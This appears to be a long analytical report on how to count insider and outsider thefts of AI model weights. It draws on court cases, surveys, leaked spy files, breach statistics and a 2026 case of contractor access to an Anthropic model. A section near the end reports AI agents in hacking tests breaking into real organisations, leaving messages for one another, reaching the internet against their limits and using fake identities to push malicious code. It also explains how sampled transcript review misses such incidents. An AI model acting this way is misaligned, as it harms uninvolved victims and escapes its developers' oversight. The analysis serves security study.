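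If prosecutors are more likely to charge thefts that benefit China, court records could give a considerably distorted picture of insider theft. Suppose companies discover 100 thefts by insiders, 20 of which would benefit China and 80 of which would benefit American rivals. If prosecutors charged half of the first group and 5% of the second, they would bring 10 China-related cases and 4 others. China-related cases would then make up 71% of the prosecutions but only 20% of the thefts. If a new attorney general halved the charging rate for China-related cases, the total would fall from 14 to 9, even though employees were stealing as much as before.

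A rise in prosecutions of AI insiders could equally result from enforcement policy. The Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted in the OpenAI case, and the US attorney called it a matter of national security, although prosecutors had alleged no link to a foreign government. If the department now gives such cases priority, more of them will reach court whether or not insiders have become more active.

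### Insider incidents that companies keep private

Surveys of employers suggest that insiders are less visible than the court cases might imply. CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, started an annual survey in 2004 with the US Secret Service and CSO, a magazine for security managers. Organisations needed to know how common insider threats were, "especially as compared to outsider threat", according to *Appendix C. CyberSecurity Watch Survey* in The CERT Guide to Insider Threats.

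Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) charts survey results from 2004 to 2017. In each year shown, between 34% and 55% of surveyed organisations had experienced at least one insider incident. The survey had 434 respondents in 2006 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2006), and a later edition covered more than 500 executives from businesses, law enforcement and government agencies.

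In that later edition, 75% of respondents said they handled insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police, according to the security company Proofpoint. CERT's summary of the 2016 survey, *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), found a slight increase in cases that organisations referred to outside parties, but most still preferred to resolve them in-house. They gave the same reasons as before, with 31% saying they could not identify the person behind an incident and a quarter saying they lacked enough information for legal action.

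These two reasons count against the view that insiders are easy to catch because they act under their own names. Many employers evidently believed that an insider was responsible but could not say which one. Some of them may have been wrong, so the surveys may also include hacks misreported as insider incidents.

The 75% figure is only a limited guide to how companies handle weight theft. It measures the share of respondents that handled incidents privately. The share of incidents handled privately may be different, because a few large organisations could account for many of them. The surveys also covered matters far less serious than stealing a model, and a company might quietly fire an employee for reading a colleague's email but call the FBI about stolen weights. Google and OpenAI both called the FBI, but their cases can't show how often other companies do, because companies that handle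 thefts privately are less likely to become known.

Respondents could also report only the incidents they had noticed. The security specialist Bruce Schneier raised this problem in *Insider Threats* (2005), which discusses a study of employees who had used computers to get back at their employers. The study found that 82% of them had behaved unusually at work beforehand, which fits Nevo's remark that somebody usually suspects an insider. But Schneier was unimpressed that most of the attackers had been caught, "since those are the ones that were noticed", and pointed out that disruption is far more noticeable than theft. An engineer who copies weights leaves everything working, so the theft is easier to miss than an attack that wrecks a network.

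### How much more visible insiders are

The surveys can be used to test the illustrative example in which hackers stole weights 10 times and insiders 5 times. It assumed that companies noticed three quarters of the insider thefts and that 80% of the noticed thefts became public. If companies instead keep 75% of the noticed thefts private and all the rest become public, the public share falls to 25%. The table shows how the expected public record changes.

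| Assumptions | Public thefts by hackers | Public thefts by insiders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | 1 | 3 |
| Companies keep 75% of discovered insider thefts private | 1 | 0.94 |
| They also notice only a quarter of insider thefts | 1 | 0.31 |
| They notice three quarters of insider thefts and keep 75% of those private, but disclose only 9% of hacks, as in one count of Aurora's victims | 0.18 | 0.94 |

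In the second row, an insider's theft is still almost twice as likely as a hacker's to become public, down from the original factor of six. In the third row, a hacker's theft is more likely to become public, so the record exaggerates hackers' lead. In the last row, an insider's theft is about ten times as likely as a hacker's to become public. All four rows use the same 15 thefts, and current evidence can't show which row's assumptions are closest to the truth for AI companies.

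Insiders are more visible than hackers only after an employer has identified them and gone to court. Before then, an insider can be just as well hidden. Ding copied files for almost a year without Google noticing, and he might have left for Beijing with them if he had not promoted his company so openly. A recruited engineer who stayed in the job and never looked for investors would be harder to find, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to prefer that kind of recruit.

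## Contractors and Claude Mythos Preview: access that is neither clearly insider nor hacking

Ding, Li and the OpenAI engineer each worked for the company whose secrets were at stake, so they are easy to classify as insiders. The people who used Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 are harder to classify. At least one worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly also used information that hackers had taken from another company. They took no weights, but thieves could steal weights the same way, and anyone compiling cases would have to decide whether to count that as an insider theft or a hack.

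### How the access became public

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release because it can attack software, according to The Next Web (2026). About 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, got early access to strengthen their own security.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

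One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reports that the group combined this person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the new model was. Hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The identities of the other users are less clear. Tom's Hardware describes them as the worker's colleagues. If so, they may have had some access of their own.

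Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond a vendor's systems. It explained more in its second Risk Report, on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April. It then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate examples for AI training, had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks.

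The April news reports and the August explanation probably describe the same incident, since the month, the model and the use of a vendor's systems match. But The Next Web's summary of the August report mentions neither the forum nor Mercor, and the April reports describe a guess rather than a flaw that yielded a key, so someone compiling cases could easily count two incidents. Fortune's headline that the users "leaked" Mythos could also lead a careless compiler to list the case with LLaMA and Miqu, although the model never left Anthropic's control.

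### When the 90 minutes began

Anthropic said it contained the access within 90 minutes, counted from when it learned of the problem. By then the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable through it for about two. Anthropic acted quickly once someone told it about the access, but its own monitoring apparently had not flagged it.

The public also doesn't know what day in April the tip arrived. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group still had access. If the tip came earlier, either that detail was out of date or Anthropic had not cut off all of the group's access. If the tip came from Bloomberg's reporters when they asked for comment, Anthropic may have learned of the access only because a member of the group had talked to the press.

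A group is more likely than a lone thief to contain someone who talks. If each person independently has a 10% chance of telling an outsider, a lone thief stays silent 90% of the time, but all five members of a group stay silent only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Hobbyists on a forum may also enjoy showing off. A recruited engineer and a foreign intelligence officer have much stronger reasons to keep quiet, so the Mythos case is a poor guide to how often such partnerships are discovered.

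Anthropic reviewed the logs afterwards and judged the risk to be low, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The contractors had used Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Zvi thought it unlikely that anyone had used the access for that purpose and worried more about distillation.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China". The case shows that the access was poorly protected, but the forum had a member with a contractor's credentials. A Chinese agency would have needed a similar contact or another way in, and the case provides no evidence that it found one.

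Anthropic's August disclosure also went beyond what the American laws described earlier would have required. California's SB 53 covers unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, but these users only sent requests to a model. Without Bloomberg's source, the public would probably have first heard about the incident four months after it happened, and only because Anthropic chose to include it in a report.

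### Three definitions of an insider

Whether the Mythos case involved an insider depends on whose permission counts, and permission to do what.

| Who counts as an insider | The contractor | The case as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's own employees | Outsider | Outside intrusion |
| Anyone who misuses access granted to them as an employee or contractor | Insider | Mixed route, if other users had no granted access |
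| Only people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights | Probably not an insider | Probably an outside intrusion |

The first definition suits an employer that wants to know whether it can trust its staff. Nobody has publicly accused an Anthropic employee of helping, so the case counts as an outside intrusion under this definition.

This report uses the second definition. The contractor had permission to work with some Anthropic models and used it to reach one that was off limits. The case was an ordinary insider case if the other users were colleagues who also had some access, and a mixed route if they were strangers from the forum.

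The third definition comes from Anthropic's description of "sophisticated insiders". A person with an API key can send questions to a model but can't normally log in to the computers that run it or copy its files. The contractor therefore probably would not count as a sophisticated insider, although every question sent with the key reached a system that processes weights.

### What makes an insider "sophisticated"

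Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains which thieves the company's main security standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop. The standard covers most criminals, activists and corporate spies, as well as "unsophisticated insiders". It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to the computers that handle the weights or can ask for temporary access.

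This definition of a sophisticated insider depends entirely on access, not on skill as the word usually implies. A careless researcher who can ask for temporary access to the weights qualifies even if nobody ever approves the request, while a brilliant programmer in another department who can't make such a request counts as unsophisticated.

Anthropic's wording also varies within the report. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", a phrase that suggests two separate groups and doesn't cover people who can only request access. The footnote combines the groups and includes those people. If ten engineers at a company had persistent access and 200 more could request it, 10 people would have the relevant access under the appendix's wording and 210 under the footnote's.

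The exclusions overlap too. Anthropic lists "insider compromise" among the methods that state programmes might use, alongside new kinds of hacking. If a foreign agency bribed an engineer with access to the weights, the theft would fit the exclusions for both states and sophisticated insiders. Adding up the thefts under each exclusion would count this one twice.

Stolen passwords also make it hard to separate insiders from hackers. ASL-3 is supposed to stop criminal gangs, but a gang might steal the password of an engineer with permanent access. It would then have a sophisticated insider's access without being an insider. Anthropic requires hardware security keys, approved devices and a second employee's consent. These measures make the theft harder, but they don't settle how to classify one that succeeds.

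### Whether cloud staff are insiders

Anthropic also runs its models in other companies' data centres, whose staff it does not employ. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this violated Anthropic's published safety commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised to protect model weights against corporate espionage teams, and Claude's weights were in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that if an executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, alter the access logs and extract the weights from memory. Anthropic would be keeping its promise only if it could stop such a team, or if the policy excluded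 these people as insiders.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and made no exception for cloud companies. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 update excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. These answers are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same standard, with the same exclusions, everywhere.

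Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He pointed to the US government's definition of an insider, which is based on authorised access rather than employment. He thought it made sense to group people with such access together, wherever they work, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

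Habryka replied that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and that Karnofsky's interpretation was unusual. Another commenter searched RAND's study of weight security and found support for both sides. One passage gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies there are others, but almost everywhere else the study mentions only employees.

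The disagreement then narrowed to what "access" meant. Habryka took the policy's wording literally, and argued that a data-centre manager who can walk up to a machine running Claude has access to a system that processes weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy was worded differently. Under his interpretation, the manager would not be a sophisticated insider. He guessed that such a manager would find it quite difficult to copy the weights, but he was not confident.

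Habryka thought the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. The difference matters for the kind of calculation Nevo used to illustrate insider risk. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with 100 people and about 95% with 3,000. Broadening the definition would therefore make insiders look far more dangerous without changing anyone's behaviour, because some of the risk previously attributed to outsiders would be attributed to insiders.

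Habryka has the better case about the wording, which even Karnofsky said did not match what he meant. That does not show that a cloud company is likely to steal weights, and Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy, but the footnote in Anthropic's February report still refers to "systems that process model weights" and does not mention cloud companies. If a Microsoft technician stole Claude's weights, Anthropic could call it insider theft and Habryka could call it corporate espionage, even if they agreed on the facts.

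### Break-ins by security researchers

A break-in can be hard to classify even when nobody would attribute it to an insider. For example, a security start-up might get into an AI developer's business systems through third-party software, read some internal messages and then announce what it did.

The developer complains that the start-up broke the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. The start-up replies that it followed the rules.

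That dispute would affect the count. A bug bounty gives outsiders permission to test a company's systems under certain conditions. If the start-up kept to those conditions, its work was an authorised test that someone counting attacks might leave out, but if it broke them, the same work was an outside intrusion. The public might have only the two companies' accounts, and a company that sells security gains if a break-in looks serious, while the developer gains if it looks minor.

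A break-in of this kind would become public because the intruder wanted publicity, so it could not show how often intruders with reasons to stay silent had done the same. It also would not show that an intruder could have taken the weights, which may have extra protection. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so copying several terabytes would take longer and be easier to notice.

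### Workers hired under false names

A foreign agent can also get inside a company by applying for a job. North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or invented identities, largely to earn money for the state. KnowBe4, a security training company, announced in July 2024 that it had hired one of them as a software engineer. He had passed video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert when his new work laptop began loading malware, and the company said he had gained no access to its data.

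Such a worker is an outsider when interviewed and is granted access soon afterwards. Someone compiling incidents will record an insider if they classify by access, but if they classify by how the person got that access, they may record a state operation that used a false identity, much as a hacker might use a stolen password. KnowBe4 discovered its impostor because of the malware. An impostor who did the assigned work and quietly copied files would have been harder to notice, and many employers would be too embarrassed to announce such a hire.

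About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through vendors' human feedback platforms, and the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its August report that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026. These jobs let people use the models but did not give them access to the weights. But they show that the people with some access whom a developer has not vetted itself can far outnumber the few thousand employees it has.

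### Ten cases and two majorities

The treatment of mixed cases can decide which route appears more common. Suppose investigators have established every fact about ten thefts of model weights. In four, hackers acted alone. In three, employees acted alone. The remaining three were mixed:

- An engineer sold a password to a criminal gang.
- A contractor shared a key with friends who had no permission to use it.
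- A state-backed worker, hired under a false name, let the state's hackers into the network.

One person compiling cases counts the last three thefts as insider cases, on the grounds that they would have failed without someone on the inside, while another counts them as hacking, on the grounds that outsiders entered the company's systems without permission in all three.

| Rule for mixed cases | Hacking | Insider | Mixed |
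|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count them as insider cases | 4 | 6 | |
| Count them as hacking | 7 | 3 | |
| Count them separately | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first compiler can report that insiders were responsible for 60% of thefts, and the second that hackers were responsible for 70%. Neither has made a mistake, and more evidence about the ten thefts would not resolve their disagreement. A compiler who counts each mixed case in both columns gets seven hacks and six insider cases, a total of 13 when only ten thefts took place.

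More generally, let *h* be the number of thefts by hackers alone, *i* the number by insiders alone and *m* the number of mixed cases. The two rules give opposite majorities whenever the difference between *h* and *i* is smaller than *m*. In the example, the difference is 1 and *m* is 3. With 60 hacks, 30 insider thefts and 10 mixed cases, hackers would have a majority under either rule, and the choice of rule would change only the size of that majority. If a compiler publishes all three numbers, readers can check whether the ranking depends on the rule.

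Real investigators often can't supply those three numbers. Google looked into possible inside help after Operation Aurora and published no conclusion, and many victims of BRICKSTORM no longer had the logs that might have shown how the intruders first got in. Suppose an employee secretly helped in two of the four thefts that seemed to involve only hackers. The true figures would then be two thefts by hackers alone, three by insiders alone and five mixed cases. The insider share would rise from 60% to 80% under the first compiler's rule, while the hackers' share would stay at 70% under the second's.

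## Intrusions counted from the intruder's own records

Many BRICKSTORM victims could not tell how the intruders first got in, but the intruders presumably knew. Whether or not the victim notices, a spy agency records what it has taken so that it can pass the material on, pay its sources and justify its budget. Outsiders occasionally get hold of these records.

A thief's own records include thefts that never became public, so they supply the total that a list of publicly known cases lacks. If an agency's files record *n* thefts, and *k* of them were already public when the files came out, *k* / *n* is the observation probability for that agency's thefts in that period. Analysts could use it to estimate how many similar thefts remain hidden. If they asked the victims instead of searching newspapers, they would get the share of thefts that victims noticed. Thieves' records can also mislead,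 because officers exaggerate their successes to please superiors and a file may count documents or targets rather than thefts.

### The Farewell dossier

In spring 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began passing its files to French counter-intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He worked in Directorate T, which collected Western science and technology. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him that July. Gus Weiss, who worked on the material while on Reagan's National Security Council staff, later wrote in the CIA's journal that Vetrov had supplied about 4,000 documents. They identified more than 200 of the directorate's officers stationed in the West and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

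The files also covered what Soviet industry had asked for. A government commission gathered requests from the weapons ministries and assigned them to the KGB and other bodies as collection tasks. Historians of the KGB cite 3,617 tasks for 1980, of which the collectors completed 1,085 (30%) within the year. No survey of victims could have produced that figure, since victims rarely learn what a thief wanted and failed to get. But it isn't a success rate for thefts, because the collectors could complete some tasks without stealing anything. They recruited employees of Western companies and placed officers in trade and scientific delegations, but they also bought restricted equipment through front companies and gathered published research.

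Western governments had known for years that the Soviet Union was trying to steal their technology, and had caught some of the people involved. Weiss recounts that a Soviet visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. But they had not known the scale of the effort. The files persuaded Weiss that Soviet military and civilian research depended heavily on Western work. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and in 1984 West German police arrested Manfred Rotsch, a planning manager at the aircraft maker MBB, after a lead that historians trace to Vetrov. Nevo's remark that somebody usually suspects an insider may still be true of most cases, but Rotsch had spied for years before Vetrov's papers exposed him.

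Even so, the dossier doesn't provide a value for *k* / *n*. The published accounts do not seem to compare the 100 or so leads with the names that Western services already had, and some of the leads may never have become public.

### The i-Soon leak

On 16 February 2024, someone posted on GitHub more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's police and intelligence agencies. Nobody has publicly established who did it. The leaked chats included staff complaints about pay, which made a disgruntled employee an obvious suspect.

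The Washington Post reported that one spreadsheet listed 80 foreign targets that i-Soon's hackers appeared to have breached. The entries included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and three terabytes of call records from LG U Plus, a South Korean phone company. If the LG U Plus entry is accurate, a fairly small contractor took as much data from a large company as someone stealing model weights might need to take. But i-Soon made its money by selling stolen data, so it had reason to overstate what it held.

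Some of this activity was already public but had not been linked to i-Soon. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks matched details in the files to a 2022 attack involving Comm100, a Canadian maker of customer-chat software, and to a campaign against Tibetan groups that the Canadian research group Citizen Lab had described in 2019.

In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers over intrusions between 2016 and 2023. Prosecutors alleged that the company had worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's police and state security ministries, and had billed roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. All ten defendants were at large. The department named some of the victims, including the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, and described others only by type, such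 as a large religious organisation in the United States.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 80 targets were publicly known to be victims before the leak. A researcher could try to count them using news archives and company filings. Finding out how many had noticed the hackers would be harder, since targets that kept quiet before the leak may prefer to stay quiet.

Neither archive can show whether insiders or hackers pose the greater risk. Directorate T worked through people, at a time when foreign spies could seldom reach a company's computers from abroad, so its files cover recruits, visitors and purchases. i-Soon sold hacking services, so its files list hacks. The difference between 100 recruits and 80 breached targets reflects the different work these organisations did, four decades apart.

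Files from an agency that both recruits insiders and uses hackers would be more useful. China's Ministry of State Security recruits people and has also bought from the hacking contractor i-Soon, so one of its bureaus might hold a list of both kinds of theft, but no such list has become public. Even a list like that would leave out employees who steal for personal gain, because they appear in no agency's files. The KGB's records came out only through a disloyal officer, so the records of agencies with more loyal staff may never become available.

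### Hugging Face's unidentified intruder

AI models can leave fuller records than spies do. When a developer tests a model as an agent, giving it a long task to carry out by itself, the developer can store a transcript of everything the model wrote and did. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of real organisations, which neither company had intended. Neither reported that its models had taken anyone's weights, but both could count the intrusions from the models' own transcripts.

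Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets, was the victim in the first case and made it public on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems earlier that week, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was driving the agent, and it named no culprit.

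OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company apparently had not known about the break-in until Hugging Face disclosed it.

Both versions are largely right, judging by the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents were in Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside the company's own research network. They had no reason to connect this activity with Hugging Face, but on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied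 that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving, but only a comparison of their records connected the events. Hugging Face also relied on the intruder's records to work out what had happened. In a later timeline, it described reconstructing about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on another service.

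OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw some of them leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, and those on duty advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signs.

If OpenAI had stayed silent, someone compiling incidents would probably have listed the case as a hack by unknown attackers. That would have been accurate for Hugging Face, but inside OpenAI's network the agents had started with access the company gave them, much as an insider does. OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of how developers behave when a victim has noticed nothing, because Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement and had a clue that pointed to OpenAI.

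### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

The organisations affected by Anthropic's tests had no such clue. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, after OpenAI's announcement, the company reviewed 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests, each a single attempt by a model at a task. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three different organisations. The earliest dated from April. All three happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, on machines that both companies wrongly believed had no internet access.

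Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out otherwise, so Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's announcement had made awkward questions likely.

The evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months, and Anthropic found it within two days of looking. Before July, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for things a model does often but is likely to miss rare events. For example, a developer that checks a random 5% of its runs has a 5% chance of catching the relevant run if an incident involves only one, and about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95^4)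 of checking at least one relevant run if it involves four. Two of Anthropic's three incidents involved one run each, and the other involved four.

Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support that complaint. Casar also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, saying Anthropic had not answered the first time.

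The first search also missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set that the search had overlooked, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

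Finding four known cases again is reassuring, but it is not a demanding test of the search. A search that misses a third of all incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time ((2/3)^4), assuming it finds or misses each one independently. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search this large.

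### How many victims had noticed

Hugging Face and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July are the only victims for which there is public information on whether they noticed the intrusion before anyone told them. One of the three had noticed it.

| Whose systems or accounts the models entered | Noticed before being told? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes |
| Two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July | No |
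| The third organisation in Anthropic's July account | Not public |
| Anthropic's January incident | Not public |
| Four accounts on other services, used by OpenAI's agents | Not public |

Anthropic wrote at the end of its July account that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", which would make the fraction one in four. But the same account shows that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation, so it could not have known whether that organisation had detected the activity.

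The missing answers leave a wide range for the share of victims that noticed. Counting the January incident as one victim gives five organisations, of which between one and three had noticed. With the four accounts that OpenAI added in late July, the range runs from one in nine to seven in nine. One of those accounts seems to have belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Nolan (2026) reported in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named Modal in its initial report. So the transcripts may cover every intrusion, but the public gets a version that the developer has edited. The Next Web also mentions that researchers found OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites, and that in a separate case a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. Any further victims among these would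 widen the range again.

Even if the three cases were a random sample, one success in three would give a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1% to 91%. The sample isn't random, because Hugging Face's detection helped start the chain of events that led to the other cases. Excluding Hugging Face for that reason leaves none out of two, but this may overcorrect, since OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might have exposed the break-in anyway.

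The intrusion that the victim noticed was by far the busiest. Many of OpenAI's agents worked on Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, while each of Anthropic's runs involved a single copy of Claude working for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide the evidence, but a spy would try to hide it, so victims might notice spies even less often. However, an AI developer guarding its weights should be watching more closely than the average company with a website. The fraction noticed also covers only outside intrusions, so it can't be compared with the chance that an employer notices a thief on its own staff.

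Targets that notice an attack early enough never become victims, so they are left out of the fraction. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, describes an example. On 28 July the institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems, and found that in 10 of 122 test runs agents had acted against real people and organisations over the previous three days. In the most serious attempt, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Counting that maintainer alongside the three victims whose answers are public would raise the share that noticed from one in three to two in four.

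## Why incident statistics disagree about insiders and outsiders

The AI cases show whether the victim noticed the intrusion at only three organisations, so people who want more data turn to general statistics on breaches and espionage. Those statistics disagree about insiders. Outsiders caused 88% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the US telecommunications company. But among the cases of Chinese espionage against the United States collected by CSIS, a Washington think tank, only 46% involved hacking. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the "most damaging vector" of Chinese economic espionage.

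The sources disagree partly because they are making different claims. CSIS describes how often China uses hacking when it calls it the country's "preferred mode" of espionage, while Tromblay is writing about harm. The percentages also differ because the compilers collect different kinds of cases.

### Mistakes and thefts

Verizon found internal culprits in 12% of breaches, which it defines as incidents where an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. "Internal" covers employees, contractors and interns, but former employees count as external. An engineer who copies files on the last day of work is therefore an insider, but would be an outsider if they logged in and did it a week later with a password that still worked.

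Most of the people behind that 12% stole nothing. Verizon recorded 1,750 breaches caused by errors, such as sending a letter to the wrong person, and 766 in which someone deliberately misused their access. Even in the deliberate cases, the motive was convenience 60% of the time. A typical example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home.

Verizon's totals allow a rough calculation of the insider share for narrower groups of breaches:

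| Breaches counted | Insider share |
|---|---:|
| All breaches | 12% |
| All except errors | about 4% |
| Deliberate misuse and complex hacking, where the data included secrets | about 10% |
| Deliberate misuse and complex hacking, where the motive was espionage | about 2% |

The last two rows are the closest to weight theft but also the least reliable. They apply Verizon's percentages to every case in a category, although Verizon often lacked the details. It knew the culprit's job in only 89 of the 766 misuse cases. The motives are also hard to separate, because Verizon describes taking data to a competitor as financially motivated in one passage and as espionage in another. An engineer like Xuechen Li, whom xAI accused of planning to take its secrets to OpenAI, could be counted under either motive.

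Outsiders lead in every row, but the insider share varies sixfold within a single dataset.

### Who supplies the cases

Nearly a hundred organisations, including security firms, police forces and insurers, send cases to Verizon, which adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents. The latest edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes 22,625 breaches, more than any earlier edition.

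The internal share of breaches in Verizon's data fell from 18% to 12% in a year, but that doesn't show that employees became more careful or honest, because Verizon had also expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware, extortion and espionage campaigns, which are mostly carried out by outsiders. If 18 of 100 breaches are internal and a compiler adds 50 external ones, the internal share falls to 12% with no change in what insiders did. Deliberate misuse also fell over two years, from nearly 8% of breaches to under 4%, which Verizon partly attributes to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders.

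Reporting rules and the mix of data contributors also affect the figures. Insiders caused 44% of breaches in government but only 3% in professional services. Verizon explains that government bodies often have to report more kinds of incident, and in more detail, than private companies. Verizon also has fewer contributors for government, so each one has more influence on the result. The insider share varies just as widely by region, at 20% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 12% in North America and 1% in Asia and the Pacific. Disclosure laws and the location of Verizon's contributors are more plausible explanations for this than a twentyfold difference in carelessness or dishonesty between staff in Europe and Asia.

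Verizon could classify an AI developer under information, where the internal share is 11%, or under professional services, which includes scientific research, where it is 3%. The choice would change the apparent insider risk almost fourfold without adding any information about the developer.

Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for its full set of breaches. That margin covers random sampling variation but not the effect of collecting the wrong mix of cases, a limitation Verizon acknowledges by calling its data a "sample of convenience". In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat its percentages as probabilities, because a breach reaches the data only through steps much like the five described earlier.

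### How victims learn of intrusions

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates intrusions for the organisations that hire it. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The executive edition gives its sample size as more than 500,000 hours of work, but does not give the number of cases or the overall share involving insiders.

Its use of "internal" could mislead anyone comparing it with Verizon's report. Victims detected 52% of the intrusions internally, meaning their own organisation found the first evidence. That figure describes who noticed the attack, not who caused it, which is what Verizon's 12% describes.

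In the other 48% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else. An outside party, such as a security company or the police, told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did so in 14%. Attackers notified the victim more often in ransomware cases (44%) because they wanted to be paid. A spy would stay silent, so we can leave out the cases that attackers announced. Victims found about 60% of the remaining intrusions themselves (52 of every 86).

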